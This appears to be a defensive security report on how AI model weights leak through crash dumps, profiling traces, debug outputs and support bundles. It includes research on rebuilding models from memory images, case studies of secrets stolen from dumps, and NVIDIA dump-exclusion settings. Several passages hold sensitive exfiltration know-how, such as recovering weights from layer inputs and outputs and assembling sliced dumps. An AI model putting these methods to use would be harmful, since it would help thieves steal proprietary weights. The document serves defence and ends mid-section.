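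A snapshot adds little risk if it is stored with the operator's existing weight file under the same access rules, but it often goes somewhere else, under a name that doesn't mention a model. If the operator encrypts the weight file and the host decrypts it on loading, the snapshot contains the decrypted weights. Encryption by the storage service doesn't protect them from someone who has permission to read the snapshot. Old snapshots can also accumulate. By default, NVIDIA deletes automatic snapshots along with the deployment, but an operator can choose to keep them.

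A snapshot, like a GPU core dump, needs an exception to the host's egress limit, in this case for the route to storage. The operator then also has to limit what leaves the storage system.

According to NVIDIA, vLLM moves its weights from the GPU into pinned CPU buffers before the checkpoint, and these buffers are shared anonymous memory. Linux includes this type of memory in core dumps by default. If vLLM crashed while the weights were in the buffers, an ordinary core dump would probably contain them. The driver could have marked the buffers for exclusion, so the test with a recognisable pattern is still worth running.

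### Profiling traces

Three profilers are common on NVIDIA hosts, and none of them saves weights in its ordinary output.

PyTorch's built-in profiler records the name, start time and duration of each operation. It can optionally record the dimensions of the input tensors, the memory each operation reserved, and the lines of source code responsible. When it records dimensions, it may also record single numbers passed to an operation, such as a scaling factor. It doesn't record the contents of tensors.

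A related PyTorch tool, the execution trace, needs more care because it has an option to save the actual values of integer tensors for selected operations. Engineers use the trace to replay a program's sequence of operations elsewhere, and the option is meant for values that affect how fast the program runs, such as positions in a lookup table. But some compressed models store their weights as integers too, so an operator who serves such a model should check what the option saves before allowing anyone to use it.

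NVIDIA's Nsight Systems draws a timeline of the whole machine, including the CPU, the GPU and the transfers between them. If a host loads 140 gigabytes of weights onto its GPUs, the trace file contains the size, direction and timing of each transfer, but not the transferred bytes.

Nsight Compute, also from NVIDIA, examines a single GPU kernel in detail. The GPU can take only a few kinds of measurement at a time, so by default the profiler runs the kernel repeatedly and takes different measurements on each run. Because the kernel may overwrite its own input, which would change later runs, the profiler saves the GPU memory that the kernel can reach and restores the changed parts before each repeat. In an inference program, the saved memory can include weights.

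Nsight Compute keeps this temporary copy on the GPU if there is room and otherwise moves it to CPU memory. An inference host fills most of its GPU memory, so the copy is likely to end up in CPU memory, where a core dump taken while it is there could capture it. The saved report contains measurements and the kernel's machine code, but not the temporary copy.

It is less clear whether the copy can reach the disk. NVIDIA's *CUPTI Checkpoint API*, which documents a library for people who write their own profilers, lists file storage alongside GPU and CPU memory as places where a saved copy may be stored. NVIDIA therefore has code that can write GPU memory to disk during profiling, but this doesn't establish that Nsight Compute uses it. An operator can check by profiling a large kernel on a test machine with little free memory and watching for new temporary files. Engineers can avoid the copy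 by choosing a mode that reruns the whole program for each set of measurements, although this takes longer and only works if the program behaves the same way each time.

A trace without weights can still be revealing. In February 2025 the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek published PyTorch profiler traces of its own systems. One covers training, and the other two cover the stages of inference: reading the user's prompt and producing the answer. DeepSeek's models are partly divided into "experts", and each token uses only a few of them. The company spread the experts over 32 GPUs for reading prompts and 128 for producing answers.

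Anyone can open these traces in a web browser and see how long each operation takes. They can also see how DeepSeek divides the work into two batches, so that the GPUs compute one while data for the other crosses the network. A competitor could use this to make its own service cheaper. It could not recover DeepSeek's model from the traces, because they contain names, sizes and times but no weights.

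DeepSeek risked little by publishing its traces, since it had already released the model's weights publicly. It also prepared the traces for publication by simulating a perfectly even load on the experts. A leaked trace could do more commercial damage to a company that keeps its design secret, and a trace from a live service might reveal something about its traffic.

### Files that reproduce a fault

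An engineer who can't send a whole model to a colleague may send a small file that triggers the same fault. Some faults appear only with particular values, so the file often has to include real ones. This makes it more likely to contain weights than a profiling trace.

PyTorch's compiler turns a model's code into faster code for the GPU. When it fails or gives wrong results, an engineer can have it write a short script that reproduces the failing part. The script lists the operations and the dimensions of the tensors. It can load the tensors' values from separate files in the same directory, and it generates random values if those files are missing. The files can contain weights, because the compiler generally treats weights as ordinary inputs at the stage where it produces GPU code. Posting the script in a bug report reveals part of the model's design, and attaching the whole directory may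 also reveal some of its weights.

The compiler's general debugging option, TORCH_COMPILE_DEBUG, writes a directory of generated code without real values. A second option, TORCH_COMPILE_DEBUG_SAVE_REAL, adds them. The two names are easy to confuse, and the directories look much the same from outside.

Google's XLA compiler, which compiles programs written with the JAX library, has a similar pair of settings. The ordinary one saves the compiled program in one or more forms. The other, xla_dump_hlo_snapshots, also saves the inputs and results each time the program runs. JAX programs normally pass the weights in as inputs, so a snapshot of a single step on an inference host can contain all the weights the step used. If a developer has built the weights into the program as constants, an ordinary dump can contain them too. The text form shortens large constants by default, but the binary form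 keeps them whole.

SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, has an option called debug-tensor-dump-output-folder that saves the output tensors of the model's layers while it answers requests. Engineers compare these outputs with those from a version they trust. The outputs are not weights, but they are sensitive because they are computed from users' prompts.

A layer's inputs and outputs can also reveal its weights indirectly. Many layers multiply their input by a weight matrix, so Y = XW, where X holds the inputs with one row per token, W is the weight matrix and Y holds the outputs. If X has at least as many linearly independent rows as W has rows, someone who has X and Y can solve for W using W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. For an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, this requires at least 8,192 tokens, which a few long prompts would supply.

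The method recovers only approximate weights because the outputs are rounded, and the result gets worse if the inputs resemble each other. The dump also has to include both the input and the output of the same multiplication, but inference programs often merge several steps into one. With 8,192 tokens, X and Y each take up as much room as W, so the thief doesn't save any space. Still, an operator can't assume that a large dump of layer results is safe just because it contains no weights.

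SGLang's debugging code also includes a function that writes to disk any tensor an engineer specifies, including a weight matrix. Another option saves the requests from the last few minutes before a crash in a file that contains users' text but no weights.

### Support bundles

The script nvidia-bug-report.sh, which ships with NVIDIA's driver, gathers system messages, driver logs, a hardware list and the status of each GPU into one compressed support bundle. The bundle also includes internal driver data that outsiders can't easily read. It is normally a few megabytes, so it can hold at most a tiny fraction of a large model. The script still prints a warning that the bundle may accidentally include sensitive information.

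The tool sos does the same job for a whole Linux system and is common on Red Hat and Ubuntu servers. It has a plugin for each part of the system, which copies selected settings and logs. By default, sos limits the size of the logs it collects and leaves out the memory image from a kernel crash. An engineer can lift the size limit, and can add the memory image with an option in the kernel crash plugin.

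Neither tool should collect weights with its default settings. The greater danger comes from scripts that operators write for their own software, because these often copy whole directories. For example, a script might archive everything in an inference program's working directory, which holds 20 megabytes of logs. If a GPU fault then occurs while core dumps are enabled, the driver by default writes its dump to the same directory. The next time the script runs, it includes the dump, which may be 80 gigabytes.

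Someone would probably notice a bundle that large. A smaller model is easier to miss, since a dump of a few gigabytes could pass for a large set of logs. The directory where Kubernetes puts its container checkpoints and the files that PyTorch's compiler saves beside its scripts can be missed in the same way. Once a dump is inside a compressed bundle, searching the disk for its file name won't find it. Before the bundle is sent, someone needs to list its contents and look for files that were not there the last time.

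## Can a working model be rebuilt from a memory image?

Researchers have rebuilt working models from memory images many times, but the largest had 8 billion weights and the test machine had only one GPU. A leading commercial model may be a hundred times larger, split over many GPUs and run by private software. These differences make recovery harder and would stop many outsiders, but probably not someone who has files from every GPU and knows the software.

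Rebuilding a model from GPU memory is difficult because the memory holds the weights as a long run of numbers, with nothing to mark where each layer begins or what shape it has. A block of 134,217,728 bytes could be an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix of two-byte weights or a 4,096 by 16,384 one. The inference program keeps the layer boundaries and shapes in CPU memory because it needs them to direct the GPU's computations. The CPU core dump that accompanies a GPU core dump is of little use to engineers, but it may make the GPU file readable.

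This problem arises mainly with core dumps. A process checkpoint already holds both host and GPU memory, and a program restored from it on compatible GPUs can resume serving users, as *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) describes.

### Matching GPU memory to the records in CPU memory

In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) recovered models by combining images of CPU and GPU memory. They wanted to help accident investigators. In their example, a self-driving car misreads a road sign and crashes. If the car's model has kept learning since it left the factory, the only copy of the model that caused the crash may be in the car's memory.

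The AiP tool searches CPU memory for the Python object that represents the whole model and gets the names and shapes of the layers from it. It then looks for lower-level records that link each layer to an address in GPU memory, and discards records left over from deleted data. Finally, it builds an empty model with the same structure and fills in the recovered weights.

The researchers tested five model designs on three versions each of PyTorch and TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. AiP recovered every layer and weight of all 30 models, the largest of which had 94.6 million weights, and each rebuilt model was exactly as accurate as the original. The slowest recovery took 21,306 seconds (just under six hours), but no PyTorch model took more than 11 minutes. Model size had little effect on recovery time. On one version of TensorFlow, a model with 2.8 million weights took slightly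 longer than the one with 94.6 million.

The files in this experiment were close to what engineers collect after a fault. The GPU image came from the same NVIDIA request channel that engineers use to dump a hung program. The CPU image was a copy of the whole machine's memory, whereas a core dump covers one program and leaves out some of its mappings. Python normally keeps its objects in anonymous memory, which Linux dumps by default, so an ordinary core dump should usually contain the records that AiP needs, though the study did not test this.

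The two images also don't have to be taken at exactly the same instant. The researchers took the GPU image just after the CPU image, and AiP still recovered two models whose weights were changing during training. Weights on an inference host don't change, which makes the task easier.

AiP depends on knowing how a software library arranges its data structures. Each additional version of PyTorch or TensorFlow required three to five new descriptions of these structures. Writing them is modest work when the library is public, but would be much harder for an outsider when it is private.

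### Recovering the code as well

If a model's developer has invented a new kind of layer, a thief needs the code for that layer as well as the weights and a list of layers to run the model. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, February 2026) presents ZEN, a tool that can collect a model's code along with its weights, because Python keeps a compiled form of each function in memory while a program runs. In an example involving a drone, ZEN found 59,054 functions in memory and picked out the 342 that belonged to the model.

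ZEN then compares what it has recovered with a library of well-known open models and chooses the closest match. It patches the differences into a working copy of that model, so the investigator does not have to recreate the original software environment. The method relies on developers' habit of building on open models.

In tests on seven open models and 14 customised ones, ZEN matched all 21 to the correct base model and got them all running, with the same or nearly the same performance as before. Without the recovered code, 13 of the 14 customised models could not run.

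In the most heavily customised model, 83.3 per cent of the functions in the code had changed from the base model. This figure does not measure changes to the weights. ZEN ignores weight values when it looks for a match, so a company can't disguise an open model just by training it further.

The largest model tested was Llama 3, with 8.0 billion weights, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the others. The researchers checked the Llama models on 100 text samples and read the output to see whether it made sense. They also describe collecting only CPU memory for these experiments, so the Llama result is weak evidence about weights that exist only on a GPU.

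ZEN assumes that the program uses Python and a common machine-learning library, and that no hardware memory encryption interferes with taking the image. For an entirely new framework, someone would first have to work out how it stores its data. The researchers consider this possible but did not attempt it.

### What changes with a large commercial model

Neither tool's published tests include a model split over several GPUs. If the operator used tensor parallelism, someone with a dump from every GPU would still have to work out which slice is which and how to join them. The public source code of a program such as vLLM shows how it divides each matrix, so joining the slices seems to require no new discovery, though the bookkeeping could take considerable effort.

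Other ways of splitting a model change what one file contains. Some operators put successive groups of layers on different machines, so the dumps from one machine contain complete layers, but not all of them. In a model divided into experts, each GPU may hold a few complete experts and a copy of the parts that all tokens use.

Splitting a model also protects it less as dumps accumulate. A large service runs many identical copies of its model, and slices from different copies fit together if the model version and the split are the same. Suppose each dump contains one of eight slices, and every slice is equally likely. The average number of dumps needed for a full set is 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8), or about 22. An operator who saves one dump a day to shared storage and never deletes any would, on average, have the whole model there after about three weeks.

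Many operators quantise their models, storing each weight in eight or even four bits, with scaling factors that convert groups of these small numbers back to approximate weights. At four bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes instead of two terabytes. To recover the weights, a thief needs the scaling factors and the packing format. A full dump will normally include the factors because the GPU uses them too. The rebuilt model would be as good as the one customers use, but a worse starting point for further training.

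AiP looks for ordinary floating-point numbers, so someone would have to extend it to handle quantised weights. The description of the format they would need may be in CPU memory. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues studied ten Android apps that run language models on the phone. They found the model's architecture, number of layers and quantisation format in the app's memory, but they took the weights from the phone's storage, so their work supports only the point about the format.

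Private software is a bigger obstacle to an outsider than quantisation. A developer may use its own data structures, merge several matrices into one or arrange the weights in an unusual order for speed. Some developers might also scramble the weights on purpose, but such schemes have had mixed results. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes an attack on a method that alters some of a model's weights before release. The attack restored most of the altered weights accurately, and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights.

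*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) reports an attack that almost completely recovered a small language model's scrambled weights. A stronger scheme resisted the same attack, though another attack might still break it. An unfamiliar layout that nobody designed to resist analysis should offer less protection than either scheme.

### An outsider with one file

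In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes, equivalent to 16 layers of a Llama model, from GPU memory alone in about eight hours. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct pair of input and output to check the result against. Their result makes it look too strong to say, as Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues did, that it is impossible to tell where tensors begin and end in GPU memory without the records in CPU memory.

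The attack worked because vLLM normally places weights in large, regular blocks. Shuffling the blocks prevented the attack from rebuilding even a 64-megabyte model in the same time. This defends against someone who reads the memory chips or the connections between them from outside the host. However, the program and the GPU driver that writes core dumps can still read most of the weights in an orderly layout, so this kind of shuffling is unlikely to make a core dump unreadable.

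An outsider who doesn't know a model's architecture may be able to identify it from dumped weights. *GPUBreach* (2026) compared simple statistics of such weights, such as each layer's average and spread, with those of known open models. The method reliably distinguished Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma models, even after further training, and the comparison took about 15 minutes. It would not identify a secret architecture with no open relative, and the paper leaves rebuilding a working model to future work.

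One GPU core dump could therefore be enough to steal a small model based on a public design. If a large model is split over many GPUs, one dump normally contains only some of the weights, and the rest can't be recovered from it.

### An outsider with the files from every GPU

Someone who has dumps from all the GPUs and the matching CPU core dumps has all the weights and probably most of the records that describe them. If the operator uses public software such as vLLM, this person may well be able to rebuild a working model. If the software is private, they first have to reverse-engineer it. The published studies don't show how long that would take for a leading developer's system, but the thief can work offline for months without alerting anyone.

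Other diagnostic files could make a model easier to rebuild. PyTorch's allocation record links the address of each memory block to the code that reserved it, so it could supply many of the labels missing from a GPU core dump taken during the same run. A profiling trace may help similarly. The online post *reverse engineering the memory layout of gpu inference* describes reconstructing a program's GPU memory layout from raw performance events. Operators should avoid storing these files beside a GPU core dump, even if they consider the files harmless on their own.

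### An insider who has the code

An engineer who works on the inference software already knows how it arranges the weights, which number format it uses and how the slices fit together, so the missing labels or a private format would hardly hinder them.

An AI company may let many engineers read its inference code but allow only a few to copy the weights. If those engineers can also open GPU core dumps, the restriction protects the weights much less. The same applies to an outsider who has the dumps and has stolen the code separately. It is safest to assume that anyone with the code and a full set of dumps can recover the model.

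### What an incomplete or damaged copy is worth

A rebuilt model can still work well if a few of its weights are wrong. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) chilled the memory of a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, so that its contents would survive a restart, and then copied them. They recovered the architecture of every model they tried, and the weights with an error rate of 0.04 per cent. The rebuilt models lost at most 0.5 per cent of the original accuracy and were close enough to the originals for an attacker to use them to design inputs that would fool the originals.

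At the higher error rates reported in earlier experiments, the loss reached 70 per cent. Won and colleagues reduced it to under 10 per cent by training the damaged copy further, without the original training data. A GPU core dump with a few corrupted bytes should therefore count as a full copy. But these errors were scattered through a complete model, so the result does not show that a thief could reconstruct the data from a GPU whose memory was not captured.

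A large gap in the recovered weights is much more serious because each layer works on the output of the one before. If half the layers are missing, the rest can't produce sensible text. Recovering only an eighth of every layer is also unlikely to give a working model without extensive retraining. A mixture-of-experts model might cope better with losing a few experts, since each token uses only some of them.

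Anyone who can use a commercial model can collect its answers and train an imitation on them without stealing any weights, so retraining from a partial copy is worthwhile only if it gives a better or cheaper result. In the test of the stronger scrambling scheme, having the scrambled weights gave the attacker no measurable advantage in average accuracy over imitation alone. An intact slice might well help more, but none of these experiments measured how much.

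A fragment can also reveal facts about the model's design. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered the last layer and the width of commercial language models. Developers often keep the width secret, and it gives a hint of a model's overall size. The attack used only ordinary queries to the service, so a dump containing the same layer may add little to what a determined competitor could already learn.

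A file that holds only a small share of a model's weights can still be valuable. Many companies adapt an open model by adding small matrices, a method called LoRA, and leave the original weights unchanged. One of ZEN's 21 test models used LoRA. Anyone can download the open model, so only the added matrices are secret, and they often make up less than one per cent of the total. A fragment of a few hundred megabytes could therefore contain all of such a company's secret weights.

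## Has a secret ever been stolen through a diagnostic file?

Secrets have been stolen through diagnostic files at least twice. In 2023 an intruder took login tokens from files that customers had sent to the support desk of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. In 2025 hackers took private messages from the memory dumps of TeleMessage, a message-archiving service. The best-known example is a Microsoft signing key said to have leaked in a crash dump, but it is unproven, and Microsoft has withdrawn the central claim. There is no publicly known case of model weights being lost this way.

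### Microsoft's first account

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

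Storm-0558 got in by forging tokens, which a mail server accepts in place of a password. Microsoft's login system signs each token with a secret key, and the server checks the signature. The group had one of these keys, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's mail servers also accepted tokens signed with that key for business and government accounts, so the group could open almost any mailbox on the service.

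In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the group got the key, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). It set out this sequence:

1. In April 2021 the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and produced a crash dump. Microsoft's software should have removed the key, but a race condition (a bug that depends on the exact timing of events) let it stay in.
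2. Microsoft's systems did not detect the key in the dump.
3. Someone moved the dump, which staff believed to be free of keys, from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network.
4. Microsoft's credential scanning missed the key there as well.
5. Storm-0558 later compromised the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

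Microsoft had not kept its logs long enough to confirm that the group copied the dump, but it called this the most probable route. If the account were true, it would be a clear example of a secret that was accidentally included in a dump and then stolen.

### The correction

On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction above the original text, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It also said it had misdescribed the race condition, which affected whether the dump could leave the secure signing environment, not whether it contained the key. In September 2023 Microsoft had said that moving the dump was consistent with its standard process. In the correction it said only that its rules at the time had not prohibited the move, and that they now do.

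In September, Microsoft said the race condition let the key get past the software that removes secrets from dumps. It later changed its account of the bug but did not offer another explanation for that step.

Microsoft's leading hypothesis remained that operational errors let key material leave the secure environment, and that the group then accessed it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account. This version is less specific than the first because it doesn't mention a crash dump.

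The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft does not know how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key, and has no evidence that the key was ever in a crash dump. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key when it was created and an adversary with a quantum computer that could break the encryption. According to the Board, Microsoft realised soon after publishing its September account that the account was wrong, and no longer considered the crash dump more probable than the other theories. Microsoft told the Board this in November 2023 but did not correct the account for another four months. The Board objected because customers were relying on the account to judge their risk.

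The evidence connecting the compromised engineer to the theft of the key is weaker than the first account suggests. Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems there. Microsoft believes that the group had already compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020, and that the engineer then connected the device to Microsoft's network. But Microsoft has no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the theft. It connects the two because it knows of no other time that Storm-0558 entered its network.

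Many people still know only the September version. TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* now includes a paragraph about the correction, but its headline and the surrounding paragraphs still present the theft from the dump as fact. The cloud security company Wiz writes more cautiously in its threat database that the dump "may have contained" the key, but it still gives the dump as Microsoft's most likely explanation and omits the correction.

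The case is therefore poor evidence that a thief has ever got a key from a crash dump, but better evidence that one could. Microsoft found that a dump could have included key material and that someone could have moved it out of the secure environment, and it admits that its scanning has limits. More than two years passed between the April 2021 crash and the discovery of the intrusion, and by then Microsoft no longer had the logs to confirm its theory or rule it out. An operator of inference hosts would need to keep records of who made, moved and opened each dump for at least that long.

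### Okta: a stolen password opened the support files

The theft from Okta is well established. When a customer has trouble with a website, Okta's support staff routinely ask for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, which records the browser's activity so that an engineer can replay the problem. The file can include session tokens, which prove to a website that the user has already logged in. Anyone who copies a valid token can take over the session without a password.

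From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to the system where Okta kept these files. Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, reported in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023) that the intruder accessed files belonging to 134 customers and used tokens in those files to hijack the sessions of five of them.

The intruder used a service account (a login meant for software) that had permission to view support cases. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's password to that profile. Bradbury thinks the intruder most likely got the password by compromising that Google account or one of the employee's own devices.

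The failure was in storage. The customers had chosen to send the files to Okta, so a rule requiring approval for each export would probably have let them through. Bradbury's first advisory, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (2023), stressed that the support system was separate from Okta's production service, which the intruder did not affect. That separation didn't protect the tokens, because the customers had already copied them into the less protected system. Duo, a security company, reported that Okta generally recommends removing tokens and passwords from a HAR file before sharing it. The attack worked because some customers had not done so.

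Okta was also slow to find the downloads. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. Okta's investigators then searched the logs for people opening files from within a support case. The intruder had instead gone directly to a separate "Files" tab, which produced a different type of log entry. The investigators found the downloads only after another customer, BeyondTrust, gave them the intruder's IP address on 13 October. A company that logs access to its dumps could make the same mistake if people can open them in more than one way.

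### Volkswagen: anyone could download the dump

In 2024 a memory dump from an application run by Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, exposed the movements of hundreds of thousands of electric cars. Many Java programs have a monitoring add-on that lets engineers download a heap dump, a copy of the memory holding the program's working data, from a web address. Cariad had left this address switched on and reachable from the internet without a password.

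*Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is"), a talk by Flüpke and Kreil for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, described the route step by step. A search tool listed Cariad's web servers, and a second search that tried common page names found the heap dump. A standard program that extracts readable text from binary files then found a client ID and its secret, the equivalent of a username and password for software. Volkswagen told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that getting to the data had taken a very complex, multi-stage process, but the speakers plainly disagreed.

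The dump also contained the login details for Cariad's Amazon cloud storage, as heise online's *Stored in the cloud* reported. That storage held 9.5 terabytes of event data, with locations for 807,357 vehicles. The locations were accurate to about ten centimetres for more than half of the vehicles.

Here the failure came at the first step, since an outsider could get the dump without an insider's help or anyone's approval. Cariad closed the gap within hours of hearing about it from the Chaos Computer Club but, according to Flüpke and Kreil, forgot to disable one of the exposed passwords. An anonymous whistleblower discovered the data, and it is unknown whether any criminal used the dump. Cariad said it had seen no sign of access by anyone other than the club, though its analysis was unfinished at the time.

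This case matters to operators of inference hosts because a host often needs a password or key to fetch the model's weights from storage, and that credential may stay in CPU memory after the model has loaded. A small core dump with no weights in it could then give a thief access to the complete weight file. Leaving GPU memory out of dumps doesn't prevent this. The risk is lower if the credential expires soon after loading and works only from inside the operator's network.

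### TeleMessage: 410 gigabytes of dumps

A few months later, in May 2025, hackers exploited the same kind of mistake at TeleMessage, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-48927 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. TeleMessage makes modified versions of Signal and other messaging apps that archive users' messages, and the US national security adviser Mike Waltz had used one. The company's archive server gave a heap dump to anyone who opened the right web address. The hackers said the attack took about 20 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Two Exploited TeleMessage Vulnerabilities* (2025).

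This case is relevant to weights because of the amount of data taken. The journalist Micah Lee (2025) reported in *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* that on 4 May 2025 someone took thousands of heap dumps, 410 gigabytes in all, some of which contained readable messages. Lee belongs to the collective that later released the files to journalists and researchers.

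At two bytes each, 205 billion weights would take up the same space. Spread over a full day, the download needed only about 38 megabits per second, a speed many home connections reach. Under an egress limit of 3.5 gigabytes a day, roughly the text output of the busy inference host imagined earlier, it would have taken almost four months.

### How a key differs from weights

All these cases involve passwords, tokens, keys or messages, and their lessons only partly apply to weights. The most obvious difference is size. A typical signing key takes up less than two kilobytes, and a model with a trillion weights takes up about a billion times as much. Weights are easier to protect in this respect, because an egress limit can slow the theft of such a model but can't stop the theft of a key, which would fit unnoticed into almost any log file.

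In other respects, stolen weights are a harder problem, above all because nobody can revoke them. Microsoft invalidated the stolen signing key on 24 June 2023, and almost immediately saw Storm-0558 turn to phishing to try to get back into the mailboxes. Okta revoked the tokens in the stolen files. These steps stopped further use of the key and tokens, though they didn't recover what the intruders had already taken. If someone copies a model's weights, the developer can withdraw the model from its own service, but the thief's copy will still run. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of AI security threats, describes the thief as having unlimited use of the model without paying its owner, although the copy loses value as better models appear.

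Keys can also expire on a schedule. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, a month before the crash described in its September account, but it postponed the retirement, and the key still worked in 2023. If Microsoft had kept to its plan, a thief who found the key in that crash dump could not have used it.

Stolen weights are also harder to detect. A stolen key is useful only on systems that accept it, so using it leaves traces there. The State Department discovered Storm-0558 because it had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, and 1Password noticed the misuse of its Okta session. After Microsoft revoked the key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any further attempt to use it pointed to the intruder. But a thief can run stolen weights on private machines without contacting the developer, whose only evidence may be its own records of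 which files left.

### Why there may be no public case for weights

The absence of a public case is only weak evidence that the risk is small. A developer might never discover such a theft, and one that did might keep quiet. The opportunity is also fairly new, and it is rare because few companies hold weights worth stealing and NVIDIA's GPU core dumps are off by default.

Thieves may also have had easier options. Someone who breaks into the storage system can copy the complete, labelled weight file rather than piece the model together from memory contents. Others use a model's answers to imitate it, as in the campaigns against Anthropic's Claude that PromptRiskDB lists under February 2026. As developers guard their weight files more closely, copies in diagnostic files could become more attractive.

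## Can weights be kept out of the file, or removed from it?

An operator can keep almost all weights out of a crash dump by changing a few settings, and engineers can still diagnose many faults from what is left. Removing weights from a finished file is less reliable, and nobody appears to have published a tool for finding weights in one. Both are forms of scrubbing, which means keeping secrets out of a diagnostic file or removing them afterwards, and both assume that no intruder controls the host.

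### NVIDIA's options for leaving memory out

CUDA_COREDUMP_GENERATION_FLAGS is an environment variable that holds a list of options for NVIDIA's GPU core dumps, separated by commas. (CUDA is NVIDIA's software platform for its GPUs.) A program can also set the options through the driver's programming interface. The current debugger manual from NVIDIA lists ten:

| Option | Effect | What it means for weights |
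|---|---|---|
| skip_global_memory | Leaves out the GPU's main memory | Keeps out nearly all of them |
| skip_shared_memory | Leaves out the small, fast memory that groups of threads share | Keeps out fragments in use at that moment |
| skip_local_memory | Leaves out each thread's private memory | Keeps out a few stray values at most |
| skip_constbank_memory | Leaves out constant memory, which holds values such as a kernel's arguments | Little effect |
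| skip_nonrelocated_elf_images | Leaves out a second copy of the compiled GPU code | No effect, unless a developer built weights into the code |
| faulted_contexts_only | Leaves out sessions on the GPU that had no fault | Keeps out weights in healthy sessions only |
| log_only | Writes a log entry and no dump | Keeps out all of them |
| skip_abort | Lets the program continue, so that Linux writes no CPU core dump | Keeps offloaded weights out of the second file |
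| gzip_compress | Compresses the dump | No effect |
| no_errbar_at_exit | Reduces the slowdown from enabling dumps | No effect |

You recommends using the first five together. NVIDIA has since added constant memory to its documentation and grouped the five under a single "lightweight" value that programs can set in one call, according to its reference for version 13.3.

The most important option is skip_global_memory, which NVIDIA's documents describe inconsistently. The debugger manual says it leaves out global memory. The programming reference says it leaves out global data "that does not belong to any context". An inference program's weights do belong to a context, so on a literal reading of the reference they would stay in the dump. You's dump of a hung program, made with these options, contained zero bytes of global memory, which supports the manual.

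None of the ten options leaves out registers, the tiny stores where each thread keeps the numbers it is working on. An H100 GPU has roughly 35 megabytes of registers, and some of them hold weights during a matrix multiplication. This leak is tolerable for a large model because a thief would need at least 4,000 dumps to collect 140 gigabytes of weights this way, even if every register held a weight and no weight appeared twice.

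The safest option is log_only, which NVIDIA added in version 13.3. The driver records the type of error, the address of the faulty instruction and the chain of function calls, but writes no dump. To read this information, an engineer has to give the driver a log file or switch on its progress messages. In one of You's demonstrations, those messages included the name of the faulty kernel, so nobody needed the dump to find it.

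The skip_abort option prevents the CPU core dump that normally follows a GPU fault, which is useful on a host that offloads weights to CPU memory. But it is best avoided, because You found a serious bug that may let the program ignore the GPU error and carry on with corrupted data. An inference host could then give users wrong answers without anyone noticing. NVIDIA says the older setting CUDA_ENABLE_CPU_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION=0 is equivalent, so it presumably has the same bug. Operators can control the CPU core dump more safely through Linux.

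### How the options fail

One environment variable enables GPU core dumps and another limits their contents. If an operator enables dumps for a whole cluster but sets skip_global_memory in each container's configuration, a container later added from an old template will have the first variable without the second, and its first GPU fault will produce a full dump. Setting both variables in the same place makes this mistake less likely.

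Before the current options existed, engineers set CUDA_ENABLE_LIGHTWEIGHT_COREDUMP to leave GPU memory out of dumps. NVIDIA deprecated that variable in version 12.5 and removed support for it in 13.0, so an unchanged launch script that still uses it may start producing full dumps after an upgrade.

An old driver may write global memory to the dump even when the options to exclude it are set. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Cuda core dump does not work properly when many device assert happens*, a user had set all five options, but the driver still wrote 60,664,320,160 bytes of global memory. Nobody in the thread explained why. The user had version 12.8 of the CUDA software but a 535-series driver, which predates the options, so the driver probably didn't recognise them. An operator running several driver versions can't assume that one setting works on all of them.

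Some tools discard the setting that keeps global memory out of a GPU core dump. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which finds memory errors, can produce a dump when it detects an error. When the forum user goutham24693 tried to exclude global memory from that dump, the tool printed a message that it did not support the options variable and would clear it before starting the program. An engineer who runs a production server under Compute Sanitizer could therefore get a full dump even on a host with the right settings. NVIDIA's debugger has its own options for the dumps it makes on command, so an operator should check those separately.

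A software library can also undo these options. Setting options through the programming interface replaces the entire existing list, so a library that sets only the compression option would cancel skip_global_memory. Setting the options in the environment variable prevents this, because the variable takes precedence over the interface.

An inference program can query the driver for the options in force and stop before loading the weights if skip_global_memory is missing. Deliberately causing a fault on a test machine is a stronger check because the driver's progress messages show how many bytes of global memory it wrote. The operator should repeat the test after every driver upgrade.

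### Marking CPU memory as not for dumping

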